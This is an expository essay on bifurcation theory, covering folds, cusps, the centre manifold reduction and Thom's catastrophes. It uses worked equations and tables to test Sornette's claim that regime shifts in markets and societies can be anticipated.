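# Bifurcation theory and the classification of regime shifts as a basis for anticipating crises

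## Attractors, control parameters and the claim about crises

Bifurcation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how the long-run behaviour of a system changes when the conditions around it pass a critical value. Henri Poincaré introduced the word *bifurcation* in 1885. Climate scientists now apply the theory to ice sheets and ocean circulation, and ecologists apply it to ecosystems that collapse after years of apparent health. The physicist Didier Sornette has also applied it to stock markets, public debt and the fall of governments. He and several co-authors argue that complex systems can, mathematically, change regime in only a few ways, so researchers can diagnose a coming crisis in a market or a society before it breaks out.

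Mathematicians have proved part of this claim, but the rest is a conjecture about the social world. The two are easy to confuse. Distinguishing them requires a few terms, and a single equation can define nearly all of them.

### One equation with two resting states

The equation is

dx/dt = a + x − x³

The left side is the rate at which x changes with time. A *dynamical system* is a set of quantities together with a rule for how they change, and a *state variable*, here x, is a quantity whose changes the rule describes. As an illustration, let x be the mood of a market, negative for gloom and positive for confidence, though the equation isn't based on market data. The term x then represents self-reinforcement, since either mood tends to strengthen itself. The term −x³ counteracts this, weakly while x is small and overwhelmingly once x is well beyond 1 in either direction. The number a is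 a steady push from outside. It is called a *control parameter* because it appears in the rule but stays fixed, or drifts slowly for outside reasons, while x moves.

When a is 0, x stands still wherever x − x³ = 0, which happens at −1, 0 and 1. These resting points are the *equilibria*. At x = 0.9 the right side of the equation is 0.171, so x climbs towards 1. At x = 1.1 it is −0.231, so x falls back towards 1. The equilibrium at 1 is therefore an *attractor*, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances, and so is the one at −1. (In larger systems an attractor can also be a cycle or something more complicated.) The equilibrium at 0 is unstable, because even a small disturbance makes x move away from it. From 0.01, for example, x grows towards 1. Every starting value above 0 leads to 1 and every value below 0 leads to −1. Each of these ranges is the *basin of attraction* of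 its attractor, and the equilibrium at 0 is the border between them.

Near an equilibrium x\*, the state can be written as x = x\* + ε, where ε is a small disturbance. To a good approximation dε/dt = (1 − 3x\*²)ε, so the disturbance grows or shrinks like e^(λt), where λ = 1 − 3x\*² is the *eigenvalue* of the equilibrium. At the equilibria −1 and 1, λ is −2, and a disturbance shrinks to about a seventh of its size in each unit of time. At the equilibrium 0, λ is +1, and disturbances grow. A system with many state variables has as many eigenvalues, some of which may be complex numbers; the real part then gives the growth or decay, and the imaginary part an oscillation. In general, an equilibrium is linearly stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts (Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin, 2026, *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*).

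For each value of a, the equilibria are the values of x for which x³ − x = a. The curve x³ − x has a local maximum of 2/(3√3), about 0.385, at x ≈ −0.577 and a local minimum of about −0.385 at x ≈ 0.577. A horizontal line at height a crosses the curve three times if a is between these two values and once if it is outside them. So the system has three equilibria, two of them stable, when |a| is below about 0.385, and a single stable equilibrium when |a| is above it.

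| a | Lower attractor | Unstable equilibrium | Upper attractor | Eigenvalue at the lower attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | −2.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.946 | −0.101 | 1.047 | −1.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | −0.209 | 1.088 | −1.32 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | −0.339 | 1.125 | −0.86 |
| 0.38 | −0.630 | −0.523 | 1.153 | −0.19 |
| 0.3849 | −0.577 | −0.577 | 1.155 | 0 |

A *bifurcation* is a qualitative change of this kind in the possible long-run behaviour, at a critical value of a control parameter. Here the lower attractor and the unstable equilibrium meet and vanish, while the upper attractor survives. Mathematicians call this type a *fold*, or saddle-node bifurcation. Hobden and colleagues explain that a stable equilibrium shifts smoothly with the parameter as long as all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, so where such a branch of equilibria ends, at least one eigenvalue has a real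 part of zero, as in the last row of the table.

The equation is standard in the field. Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, place a copy of it at every node of a network representing interacting parts of the climate. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) uses a rescaled version as a minimal model of ecosystems, ice sheets and the ocean's overturning circulation. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their review *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, use it to explain why recovery slows near a threshold.

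### Why slow drift goes unnoticed

Suppose the system rests at −1 with a = 0, and a then rises by 0.001 per unit of time. Recovery is far faster than this drift, so x follows its moving equilibrium closely, at first trailing it by about 0.00025. In the 385 units of time that a takes to reach the threshold, x moves by 0.42. The lower attractor then disappears, and within about 25 more units of time x crosses to the neighbourhood of 1.16, a move four times as large as the earlier one, even though a is still rising at the same rate.

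An observer who recorded only x would have had little to go on. Draw a straight line through the values at a = 0 and a = 0.3, extend it to a = 0.5, and it gives x near −0.64. The only equilibrium there is at 1.19. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, makes this the main reason why bifurcations take engineers and practitioners by surprise: they extrapolate from past behaviour, and past behaviour belonged to an attractor that no longer exists. ("Dragon-kings" is his name for extreme events that are statistically of a different kind from the ordinary run.)

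Two other quantities in the table change early. At a = 0.3 the state has moved by about a fifth, but the eigenvalue has lost more than half its size, so someone who disturbed the system and timed its recovery would notice that it had slowed. The distance from the lower attractor to the edge of its basin also falls, from 1 at a = 0 to 0.45 at a = 0.3 and 0.11 at a = 0.38. A sudden push of 0.2 towards the edge is harmless in the first two cases but carries the system over in the third. Sornette describes this kind of fragility when he compares a market before a crash to a ruler balanced upright on a finger, which any whiff of air will topple. He thinks looking for the particular whiff is a waste of effort: "Essentially anything would work once the system is ripe."

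A *regime shift* is a lasting change from one attractor to another, whatever its cause. A *critical transition* is a regime shift in which slow drift takes the system through a bifurcation, the old attractor disappears or loses stability, and the system jumps to another. It is usually hard to tell whether a given historical upheaval was a critical transition or some other kind of regime shift.

### The claim

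The boldest statement of the claim is in *A Creepy World* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2013), an essay on the state of the world economy. Its title refers to creep in materials. A material under a constant load too small to break it at once may deform almost imperceptibly for years while small fractures accumulate, each adding to the load on what remains, until it suddenly breaks. Sornette and Cauwels argue that economies and societies behave in the same way, and they consider this more than a resemblance. They write that, by general theorems, there are "only a finite number of ways by which systems can change regimes", and that the changes are "not progressive but abrupt" and have universal properties. They call this a "meta-justification" for treating earthquakes, epileptic seizures and financial crashes as related.

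They name fourteen candidates for the control parameter a and leave the list open, including investor trust, debt, deficits, food prices, inequality, demographics, interest rates, house prices and biodiversity. As these drift, little seems to happen. Forecasters find a trend, fit a curve to it and believe that they understand the system, which the two call an "illusion of control".

They offer evidence for three of the candidates. For food prices, they cite Marco Lagi and colleagues at the New England Complex Systems Institute, who found in 2011 that violent protests in North Africa and the Middle East coincided with large peaks in the United Nations food price index. Lagi and colleagues argued that riots break out when the index rises above a certain value. For debt, they cite the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who studied eight centuries of crises and found that large build-ups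 of debt were the common theme. For trust, their main case is the Soviet Union. On their account, trust there wore away for decades, much as micro-fractures weaken a material, until the Chernobyl accident helped to tip the system over.

This is suggestive, but it does not establish a bifurcation in any of the three cases. A fold would produce a threshold in food prices, but so would a society with a single attractor in which unrest climbs steeply once bread becomes unaffordable. The debt record shows that debt matters to crises, but not whether two alternative attractors exist or whether debt moves an economy from one to the other. The Soviet case is an after-the-fact explanation that includes no measurement of trust.

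Sornette and Osorio had already made a more careful version of the claim in *Prediction* (2010), a chapter in a book on epilepsy. They write that mathematicians have proved, "under fairly general conditions", that the local study of bifurcations in almost arbitrarily complex systems reduces to a few archetypes, citing René Thom's 1972 book on structural stability and a textbook by Vladimir Arnold. The reduction holds only for small departures from the equilibrium that is bifurcating, where a few equations with a few control parameters describe the behaviour. They conclude that the dynamics near the bifurcation are "reducible and thus predictable to some degree". This is a much weaker claim than a general law about how civilisations change, and they concede that efforts to predict seizures had so far been unsuccessful.

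The latest restatement keeps the ambition and drops the date. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette describes large transitions as the result of a small change in one control parameter, "temperature, leverage, trust", and holds that the same warning signs appear in ecosystems, brains and markets. The signs do not give the moment of the transition. He compares the forecaster to a doctor who recognises risk factors without knowing the day on which the patient will fall ill, and calls this diagnosis as opposed to prophecy. The comparison is reasonable, but it has a price. A dated forecast can turn out wrong on the day; a diagnosis of instability can only be judged over many cases, by counting how often the alarm sounded and nothing followed. (His group has published dated forecasts as well.)

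### Four steps from theorem to forecast

To get from the mathematics to a warning about, say, sovereign debt, one has to accept four separate propositions.

1. Near the threshold, a system with very many variables behaves like a system with a few. This is the reduction that Sornette and Osorio take from Thom and Arnold. The equation above cannot show what it achieves, because it has only one variable to begin with. A stock market has millions of participants, and the reduction would have to replace them with one or two quantities.

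2. The reduced system has only a few types of transition open to it. How few depends on the number of control parameters, so a list of fourteen looks like trouble. It need not be: Hobden and colleagues point out that a system following one particular path through a space of many parameters is effectively back in the one-parameter case, where a stable equilibrium typically loses its stability in just two ways, through a fold or through growing oscillations. But few types does not mean that all of them are abrupt. Sornette and Osorio's own chapter works through a bifurcation in which the new states grow continuously out of the old one, in proportion to the square root of the distance past the threshold. The statement in *A Creepy World* that changes of regime are not progressive is too strong.

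3. Each type of transition leaves recognisable traces before it happens. For the fold, the shrinking eigenvalue makes this plausible. Sornette's list of universal signs is slower recovery from shocks, rising correlations and larger fluctuations. Yet a few lines further on he describes the approach to the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 as accelerating growth with "often decreasing or stable volatility", which is to say with price fluctuations that did not get larger. Perhaps bubbles end by a different mechanism from collapsing ecosystems. In that case the signs are not universal, and a forecaster has to know the mechanism before reading them.

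4. Economies and societies are systems of the kind to which the mathematics applies. In the equation the rule stays the same while a drifts, and x has no influence on a. Sornette himself says of most systems of interest that "their very rules evolve with time". Sornette and Osorio likewise note that the standard formulation takes control parameters as given from outside, and they go on to study a model in which the state variable helps to set its own control parameter. Many of the fourteen candidates look like that. A crash destroys trust, and rising house prices invite more borrowing, so neither trust nor debt lies outside the system in the way that a lies outside the equation.

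## What the reduction theorem proves

Mathematicians have proved the first of the four steps from theorem to forecast, the reduction from very many variables to a few. The result holds for any number of variables and covers the whole pattern of motion around the equilibrium. But it doesn't limit the number of control parameters, and it applies only close to the bifurcation.

The theorem has several names. Kuznetsov, in *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory*, calls the version with fixed parameters the reduction principle and credits the version with varying parameters to A. N. Shoshitaishvili. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, a review for physicists, calls it the Shoshitaishvili theorem. "Fundamental reduction theorem" is not a standard textbook name, but it refers to the same result, usually combined with the theory of normal forms, the simplest equations that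 show each type of bifurcation. According to Crawford, V. A. Pliss proved the theorem in 1964 for systems without growing directions, and Shoshitaishvili extended it in 1972 and 1975 to systems with growing directions and with parameters.

### The statement

Let x now stand for a list of n state variables and α for a list of k control parameters, with the rule

dx/dt = f(x, α)

Suppose that f is smooth and that the system has an equilibrium at x = 0 when α = 0. (A shift of coordinates can always put it there.) The equilibrium has n eigenvalues. Let n₀ of them have real part zero, n₋ a negative real part and n₊ a positive one. Then, for x and α close enough to 0, the system is topologically equivalent to

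du/dt = Φ(u, α)
dv/dt = −v
dw/dt = w

where u has n₀ components, v has n₋ and w has n₊. One may also replace the first equation by any other that is topologically equivalent to it.

If a system has a million variables, with one neutral direction and the rest decaying, the first equation has a single variable and the other 999,999 only shrink. Any complicated behavior near the equilibrium therefore occurs in Φ.

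Two systems are *topologically equivalent* if a continuous change of coordinates, with a continuous inverse, carries the trajectories of one onto the trajectories of the other and keeps the direction of time. It is like stretching a rubber sheet with the trajectories drawn on it, without tearing the sheet. Equivalent systems have the same number of equilibria, with the same stability, and matching cycles and basins of attraction, but distances and speeds can differ. The equations dv/dt = −v and dv/dt = −100v are equivalent because raising v to the hundredth power (and keeping its sign) turns solutions of the first into solutions of the second. The theorem can therefore use −v for every decaying direction, however fast or slow the decay.

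The last simplification loses a lot of information that a forecaster would want, including how long a recovery takes. But the construction that derives the equation for u from the original system preserves speeds, so anyone interested in timing can stop at that equation.

### How the reduction works

The construction starts by replacing f with its linear approximation, given by the matrix of first derivatives. Each real eigenvalue of this matrix corresponds to a direction, and each complex pair to a plane. Small disturbances along these directions and planes decay, grow or do neither.

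If no direction is neutral, there is nothing to reduce. By the older Hartman–Grobman theorem, the full system is then equivalent to its linear approximation near the equilibrium, and a slight change in α does not alter the pattern of trajectories. Crawford concludes that the pattern can change only if some eigenvalue reaches a real part of zero, the same condition as at the fold. In the neutral direction, the linear approximation predicts no motion for a zero eigenvalue and an oscillation of constant size for an imaginary pair, so the nonlinear terms determine what happens.

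In the linear approximation, the neutral directions span a flat line, plane or higher-dimensional space, and a state that starts in it stays in it. In the full system, the nonlinear terms replace this space with a curved surface of the same dimension, the *centre manifold*, which is tangent to the flat space at the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts on the centre manifold stays on it for as long as it remains near the equilibrium. When there are no growing directions, nearby trajectories approach it exponentially fast and then move along with it. Any equilibrium or cycle that lies wholly within the neighbourhood must be on it, which is why Crawford says that restricting attention to it involves "no loss of generality".

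If there are growing directions, most starting points leave the neighbourhood, so a real system would rarely be found there. The case n₊ = 0 is therefore the relevant one for a market or a state that has been stable for years.

There is a snag. The centre manifold belongs to the equilibrium at α = 0, exactly at the bifurcation, whereas the interesting changes take place on either side of it. Crawford credits David Ruelle and Floris Takens (1971) with the remedy, which is to count the parameters as extra state variables that never move:

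dα/dt = 0

The enlarged system has n + k variables and k additional zero eigenvalues. Its centre manifold has n₀ + k dimensions and extends over a range of values of α. Because α does not change, a trajectory that starts in a slice of this manifold at constant α stays in that slice. Each slice has n₀ dimensions, and the motion on it is du/dt = Φ(u, α).

The device treats the parameters as constant, but in the cases that interest Sornette they drift. *Random Switching near Bifurcations* (2019) notes that the classical approach assumes a parameter that moves infinitely slowly, and contrasts this with one that switches abruptly across the threshold. For slow drift, the theorem is a good approximation as long as the system adjusts faster than the parameters drift. Close to a fold it no longer does, because recovery becomes slower than any fixed rate of drift.

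### Two variables become one

A small system shows all of this at work:

dx/dt = m + x² − xy
dy/dt = −y + x²

Here x and y are single quantities and m is the only control parameter. When m = 0, there is an equilibrium at x = 0, y = 0. The first equation has no linear terms in x or y, and the second has only −y, so the x direction is neutral, with eigenvalue 0, and the y direction is decaying, with eigenvalue −1.

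Now add dm/dt = 0 and look for the centre manifold as a surface y = h(x, m). It passes through the origin and is tangent there to the plane y = 0, so h has no constant or linear terms:

h = ax² + bxm + cm² + terms of third order and higher

On the surface y changes only because x does, which means that dy/dt equals ∂h/∂x times dx/dt. Putting in both equations of the system gives

(∂h/∂x)(m + x² − xh) = −h + x²

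To second order the left side is (2ax + bm)m, or 2axm + bm². The right side is (1 − a)x² − bxm − cm². The two must agree for all small x and m. The x² terms give a = 1, the xm terms give b = −2a = −2, and the m² terms give c = −b = 2. Hence

y = x² − 2xm + 2m²

to second order. The result has a simple reading. If x stood still, y would settle at x². But x moves, at a speed of about m near the origin, and y trails behind it; the two other terms are the correction for the lag.

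Putting this expression for y into the first equation leaves an equation in x alone:

dx/dt = m + x² − x³ + 2mx² − 2m²x + terms of fourth order and higher

To see that this is a fold, it is enough to check two coefficients. At m = 0 the right side begins with x², whose coefficient is 1, and its derivative with respect to m at the origin is also 1. Kuznetsov shows that when neither number is zero, an equation with one neutral variable and a zero eigenvalue is equivalent near the origin to du/dt = α + u² or du/dt = α − u², the normal form of the fold. The plus sign applies here. So the original pair of equations is equivalent, near the origin, to

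du/dt = m + u²
dv/dt = −v

For m below 0, the first of these has a stable equilibrium at −√(−m) and an unstable one at +√(−m). As m rises, they meet at m = 0 and then vanish. The cubic terms shift the two equilibria a little without changing this sequence.

The system is simple enough to check directly. At equilibrium, setting dy/dt = 0 gives y = x², and setting dx/dt = 0 then gives m = x³ − x². The table compares the exact equilibrium positions with those from the fold equation.

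| m | Stable, fold equation | Stable, full system | Unstable, fold equation | Unstable, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | −0.0100 | −0.00995 | 0.0100 | 0.01005 |
| −0.01 | −0.100 | −0.096 | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| −0.1 | −0.316 | −0.280 | 0.316 | 0.413 |
| −0.2 | −0.447 | −0.381 | 0.447 | none |

The agreement is excellent close to the bifurcation and rough at m = −0.1. It fails completely in the last row because the unstable equilibrium no longer exists. That equilibrium disappears at m = −4/27 (about −0.148) in a second fold at x = 2/3, where it meets another stable equilibrium that the reduced equation does not contain.

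The one-variable description fails before that. At m = −0.01 the eigenvalues of the stable equilibrium are about −0.22 and −0.98, so after a disturbance y quickly approaches a value determined by x, and one variable is enough to describe the slower recovery that follows. Below about m = −0.047 the eigenvalues form a complex pair. Both variables then recover at the same rate, in a damped oscillation, so there is no slow variable to reduce the system to.

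Past the bifurcation, the reduced equation is even less informative. For m above 0, u goes to infinity under du/dt = m + u², but the full system still has one equilibrium, near x = 1, y = 1. At m = 0.01 its eigenvalues are about −0.00005 ± 1.02i, so a small oscillation around it takes some 20,000 units of time to shrink to about a third of its size. The fold equation shows that the old resting state is about to vanish, but not that the system has another one or that it will settle there so slowly. This matters a good deal for the theory of crises because how deep a crisis goes and what comes after it depend on states that may lie far outside the neighbourhood of the bifurcation.

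The fast variable affects the coefficients of the reduced equation, even though it no longer appears there. Kuznetsov warns that setting it to zero instead of calculating h can therefore give the wrong answer about stability. This would have done little harm in the example, where y = 0 also leaves m + x². But in the system dx/dt = x³ + xy, dy/dt = −y − 2x², setting y = 0 turns the first equation into dx/dt = x³, and disturbances grow. On the centre manifold, y is about −2x², which turns the equation into dx/dt = −x³, and disturbances die out.

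### Fewer variables, but as many parameters as before

The reduction took the example from two state variables to one but kept its single control parameter. In general, reduction keeps every parameter. In the statement of the theorem that Kuznetsov contributed to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Centre manifold*, the system may have any number of parameters, and all of them reappear in the reduced equation. A model of an economy with a million variables and the fourteen parameters that Sornette and Cauwels name would still have fourteen parameters even if its variables were reduced to one.

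Accounts of the theorem often blur this. When Sornette and Osorio speak of a few equations with a few control parameters, the few equations come from the reduction theorem, at least when few directions are neutral. The few parameters need a separate argument, which one can follow by giving the example a second parameter, n:

dx/dt = m + nx + x² − xy
dy/dt = −y + x²

(From here on n is this parameter, no longer the number of variables.) The eigenvalues at the origin for m = n = 0 are 0 and −1 as before, and the centre manifold is the same to second order. The reduced equation, again to second order, is

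dx/dt = m + nx + x²

and both parameters are still in it. Now measure x from a different starting point by writing z = x + n/2. The equation becomes

dz/dt = (m − n²/4) + z²

and only the combination μ = m − n²/4 matters. What merged the two parameters was a change of variable in the equation that the reduction had left behind. This is the work of normal-form theory, and the theorem's last clause, which allows any equivalent equation in place of du/dt = Φ(u, α), is where it joins on. For a fold, one combination of the parameters is enough, whether the model has two of them or fourteen. Other bifurcations need more, and the number needed is the bifurcation's codimension.

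A few numbers govern the approach to a typical bifurcation, but they may not be numbers that anyone records. Suppose two countries both have m = 0.01, with n = 0.3 in the first and n = 0.1 in the second. Then μ is −0.0125 in the first, which has a stable equilibrium, and 0.0075 in the second, which has lost it. A statistician who tracked only m could not tell them apart.

The theorem reduces the system to n₀ variables, where n₀ is the number of eigenvalues with real part zero, but it doesn't guarantee that this number of neutral directions is small. In a typical system with one parameter, n₀ is one or two, but conservation laws and symmetries can raise it. For example, in a model where the total amount of money is fixed, a direction that changes the total is neutral whether or not a bifurcation is near.

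Crawford explains that the full series of coordinate changes needed to put an equation in normal form to every order typically diverges. In practice, one makes a finite number of these changes and then has to consider what the neglected terms could do. For the fold, Kuznetsov's book includes a proof that the higher-order terms do not change the local picture.

### Assumptions and reach

Some of the conditions can be relaxed. A version of the theorem holds for models that step from one year or quarter to the next instead of changing continuously. In these models, the neutral directions are those in which a disturbance keeps its size from step to step. Kuznetsov applies this version to successive returns of a cycle, which extends the method from equilibria to cycles. He also notes that centre manifolds exist for many systems with infinitely many variables, and his encyclopedia article mentions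 equations with delays, in which the rate of change depends on past states.

A system can also have more than one centre manifold, but the reduced equations they give are all equivalent. In Kuznetsov's example, dx/dt = x², dy/dt = −y, the line y = 0 is a centre manifold, and so is the curve that follows y = βe^(1/x) for negative x and y = 0 from there on, for any constant β. These curves all have the same power series at the origin. With β = 1, the curve is only 0.000045 from the line at x = −0.1 and about two billionths away at x = −0.05.

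Smoothness is a more serious requirement. Consider an equation with a kink:

dx/dt = m + |x|

For m below 0 it has a stable equilibrium at x = m and an unstable one at x = −m. They meet at m = 0 and vanish, just as in a fold. But the eigenvalue of the stable equilibrium is −1 for every negative m, so recovery from a small disturbance does not slow as m approaches 0. With a smooth rule, recovery would slow, because a stable equilibrium can disappear only after an eigenvalue has reached zero. The slowdown that makes a fold look predictable therefore depends on smoothness, and a model in which lenders call in loans the moment a price crosses a set level is not smooth.

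The theorem also depends on a gap between the neutral directions and the decaying ones. At the bifurcation itself a system with finitely many variables always has one, since every eigenvalue outside the neutral group has a real part different from zero. (With infinitely many variables one has to assume it.) But the gap can be narrow. Replace −y in the original example by −gy, so that g is the rate at which the fast variable decays. The same calculation as before then gives

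y = x²/g − 2xm/g² + 2m²/g³

For g = 1 the coefficients are 1, −2 and 2. For g = 0.1 they are 10, −200 and 2,000, and the approximation is good only for much smaller x and m. The second fold, where the unstable equilibrium disappears, is at m = −4g²/27, which is about −0.148 for g = 1 and −0.0015 for g = 0.1. Below that value of m, the unstable equilibrium of the fold equation has no counterpart in the full system. Making the fast variable ten times slower therefore makes the range of negative m in which the full system has both of the fold equation's equilibria a hundred times smaller.

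This also shows why the size of the neighbourhood is a weak point in applications. The theorem establishes that a neighbourhood exists, but Crawford remarks that its size is generally unknown. In the example, its limits can be worked out because the equations are known in full. Without equations, nobody can tell whether a debt ratio that has risen for ten years is now inside the region where the reduced equation holds, or whether that region is so small that the system will cross it within hours.

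Finally, to use the reduction, one has to find the neutral direction, which is an eigenvector of the matrix of derivatives at the bifurcation. One can calculate this eigenvector from the equations but usually can't guess it without them. In the example, the equations were written so that the neutral direction was x. In a market, it would more likely be a weighted combination of prices, loans and holdings.

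Measuring the wrong quantity can hide the approach of the bifurcation. Suppose an observer of the original system records y but not x. When m = −0.01, a disturbance along the slow direction moves y about a quarter as far as it moves x. When m = −0.0001, much closer to the fold, it moves y only about a fiftieth as far. y still recovers at the same slow rate as x, but the signal in y fades as the bifurcation approaches, and in real data noise would soon hide it.

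## Why the number of control parameters limits the possible transitions

The reduction theorem removes state variables but keeps every control parameter, so it does not by itself limit the number of possible bifurcations. Counting the conditions that each bifurcation requires reduces the possibilities. These conditions must hold at the same moment, and a system whose parameters drift typically meets only one at a time.

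### Counting conditions

In the equation dx/dt = a + x − x³, a fold requires the system to be at rest, so a + x − x³ = 0, and its eigenvalue to be zero, so 1 − 3x² = 0. These two equations in two unknowns, x and a, have only isolated solutions, at a ≈ ±0.385. For every a there is some x at which the system is at rest, so only the zero-eigenvalue condition restricts a.

If the strength of the self-reinforcement also varies, the equation becomes dx/dt = a + bx − x³. The same two requirements leave one unknown free, so the folds form a curve in the plane of a and b. With a third parameter they would form a surface, and in a model with the fourteen parameters of Sornette and Cauwels, a thirteen-dimensional boundary. Kuznetsov defines the *codimension* of a bifurcation as the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of this boundary. It equals the number of independent conditions,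 so the fold has codimension one regardless of the number of parameters.

In a parameter space of any dimension, a boundary of codimension one, such as a curve in a plane, has two sides, and a path from one side to the other has to cross it. A set of codimension two, such as a point in a plane or a curve in three-dimensional space, does not divide the space around it, so a path will typically miss it.

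"Typically" has a precise meaning here. For systems that move downhill on a potential, *Classification of Singularities and Bifurcations of Critical Points of Even Functions* (2012) takes typical families to be those that form an open and dense subset of all families. "Open" means that a typical model stays typical under any small enough change to its equations, and "dense" means that an arbitrarily small change can make any exceptional model typical. Mathematicians call such properties *generic*. Genericity concerns equations and doesn't give probabilities. A typical model can also lie close to an exceptional one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, Kuehn (2018) studies a predator-prey model near a codimension-two point and finds that warning signs derived from the simple normal forms can mislead there.

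### One parameter: fold or Hopf

A stable equilibrium reaches a bifurcation when the largest real part among its eigenvalues rises to zero. Hobden and colleagues describe the ways this can happen. One real eigenvalue may reach zero, which is one condition. The real part of a complex-conjugate pair may also reach zero, which is still one condition because both eigenvalues have the same real part. Two real eigenvalues reaching zero together would be two conditions, and varying a single parameter typically can't satisfy both.

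With one zero eigenvalue, the reduction to the centre manifold leaves an equation in one variable, whose right side begins with a term in x² at the bifurcation. The bifurcation is then a fold, unless the coefficient of x² is also zero, which would be a second condition. With a complex pair, the reduced system has two variables and the result is a *Hopf bifurcation*, in which the equilibrium loses stability through oscillations.

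Textbooks usually list several other bifurcations alongside these two. The table gives their normal forms, where r is the distance from the equilibrium and θ is the phase of the oscillation.

| Bifurcation | Normal form | As μ rises through 0 | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | dx/dt = μ + x² | A stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and vanish | None |
| Hopf | dr/dt = μr − r³, dθ/dt = 1 | The equilibrium loses stability and a stable cycle of radius √μ grows from it | None |
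| Transcritical | dx/dt = μx − x² | The equilibria at 0 and μ exchange stability | An equilibrium that exists for every μ |
| Pitchfork | dx/dt = μx − x³ | The equilibrium at 0 loses stability to a new pair at ±√μ | Symmetry between x and −x |
| Cusp | dx/dt = a + bx − x³ | (two parameters, a and b) | A second parameter |

The Hopf, pitchfork and cusp forms can also have a plus sign before the cubic term, which makes the new cycle or the outer equilibria unstable.

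The transcritical bifurcation occurs naturally in models of epidemics. If x is the number of infected people, zero is an equilibrium whatever the contact rate, because an infection that nobody has cannot spread. But suppose a few cases arrive from abroad:

dx/dt = 0.01 + μx − x²

The stable equilibrium now rises smoothly from about 0.01 at μ = −1 to 0.1 at μ = 0 and 1.01 at μ = 1, and there is no bifurcation at all. With −0.01 in place of 0.01, there are two folds, at μ = −0.2 and μ = 0.2, and no equilibrium between them. To see why, write ε for the added constant and z for x − μ/2. Then

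dz/dt = (ε + μ²/4) − z²

which is a fold with the single parameter ε + μ²/4. When ε is 0, this parameter falls to zero as μ rises and then increases again, so the path touches the fold boundary and turns back. (Kuznetsov sets the proof as an exercise.) Touching a boundary without crossing it is as exceptional as hitting a point. The slightest shift makes the path either miss the boundary or cross it twice.

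The codimension of a bifurcation depends on which class of systems is being considered. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) lists the transcritical, fold and Hopf bifurcations as having codimension one. Kuehn calls the fold the only generic bifurcation in systems with one variable. Both are right, because the transcritical bifurcation has codimension one if something guarantees that an equilibrium exists at every parameter value. Without that guarantee, a modeller should not expect to see it.

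The pitchfork needs a rule that treats x and −x alike, which excludes any constant or x² term. A model of two political parties with identical rules and resources would have this symmetry. Give one of them a small advantage:

dx/dt = 0.01 + μx − x³

The favoured state now grows smoothly, passing 0.215 at μ = 0. The rival state appears separately, in a fold at μ ≈ 0.088, and a system already in the favoured state shows no sign of this fold. Rivals in politics or business are rarely exact mirror images, so an exact pitchfork in a social model usually reflects a simplification by the modeller.

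### The cusp and two ways across it

With two parameters, the equation

dx/dt = a + bx − x³

contains a good deal more. Its equilibria satisfy a = x³ − bx, and their eigenvalue is b − 3x². At a fold the eigenvalue is zero, so b = 3x², and putting this into the first equation gives a = −2x³. Hence a² = 4x⁶ and b³ = 27x⁶, and the folds lie on the curve

27a² = 4b³

The curve's two branches meet in a sharp point, the *cusp*, at a = b = 0, and enclose a wedge that widens as b grows. The system has two attractors inside the wedge, with an unstable equilibrium between them, and one attractor outside it. Setting b = 1 gives the equation of the first section.

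| b | Folds at a = | Length of the jump at a fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ±0.048 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | ±0.136 | 1.22 |
| 1 | ±0.385 | 1.73 |
| 2 | ±1.089 | 2.45 |

Suppose a system starts at a = −0.6, b = 1, where its only equilibrium is x = −1.22, and conditions eventually change to a = 0.6, b = 1, where its only equilibrium is x = 1.22. On the direct route, b stays at 1 while a rises. When a passes −0.385, the system enters the wedge and a second attractor appears far above the current state, with no effect on x. When a passes 0.385, x jumps to that attractor, as in the first section. If a then falls, x stays on the upper branch until a reaches −0.385. This dependence on the direction of travel is *hysteresis*.

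On the other route, b first falls from 1 to −1, which takes x from −1.22 to −0.49. Then a rises to 0.6, and x moves smoothly through 0 to 0.49. Finally, b returns to 1 and x climbs to 1.22. This path goes around the point of the wedge and never meets a fold. The two routes have the same starting and ending conditions and states, but only the direct one includes a sudden jump.

Passing exactly through the tip of the wedge does not produce a jump either, because at a = b = 0 the equation is dx/dt = −x³, whose equilibrium at 0 is still stable. Kuehn shows that the version with +x³ does jump at this point, but only if b is rising and a is momentarily constant there. The sides of the wedge become parallel to the b axis at the tip, so a path along which a is still changing meets a fold before it reaches the tip.

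Kuznetsov proves that every typical system with one state variable and two parameters behaves like one of the two versions of the cusp near a cusp point. One condition is that the parameters act independently. In dx/dt = p + q + x − x³, for instance, only the sum of the two parameters matters, so no choice of p and q leads to a cusp. A long list of economic indicators may likewise reflect only a few independent influences.

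### Thom's list

René Thom took this counting much further for systems that always move downhill on some potential V. With one state variable, the rule is dx/dt = −dV/dx, and the system behaves like a ball rolling through thick honey into the nearest valley. The cusp equation has V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax. Such a system cannot oscillate, because it would have to climb back uphill, so it has no Hopf bifurcations.

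For systems with up to four parameters, Thom found seven *elementary catastrophes*, the forms that V can take, up to sign and a change of coordinates, near a point where valleys and ridges merge. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Thom catastrophes* lists them, with u, v, w and t as the parameters:

| Name | Parameters | State variables | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³ + ux |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴ + ux + vx² |
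| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵ + ux + vx² + wx³ |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + xy² + ux + vx² + wy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ux + vx² + wy |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶ + ux + vx² + wx³ + tx⁴ |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x⁴ + xy² + ux + vx² + wx³ + ty |

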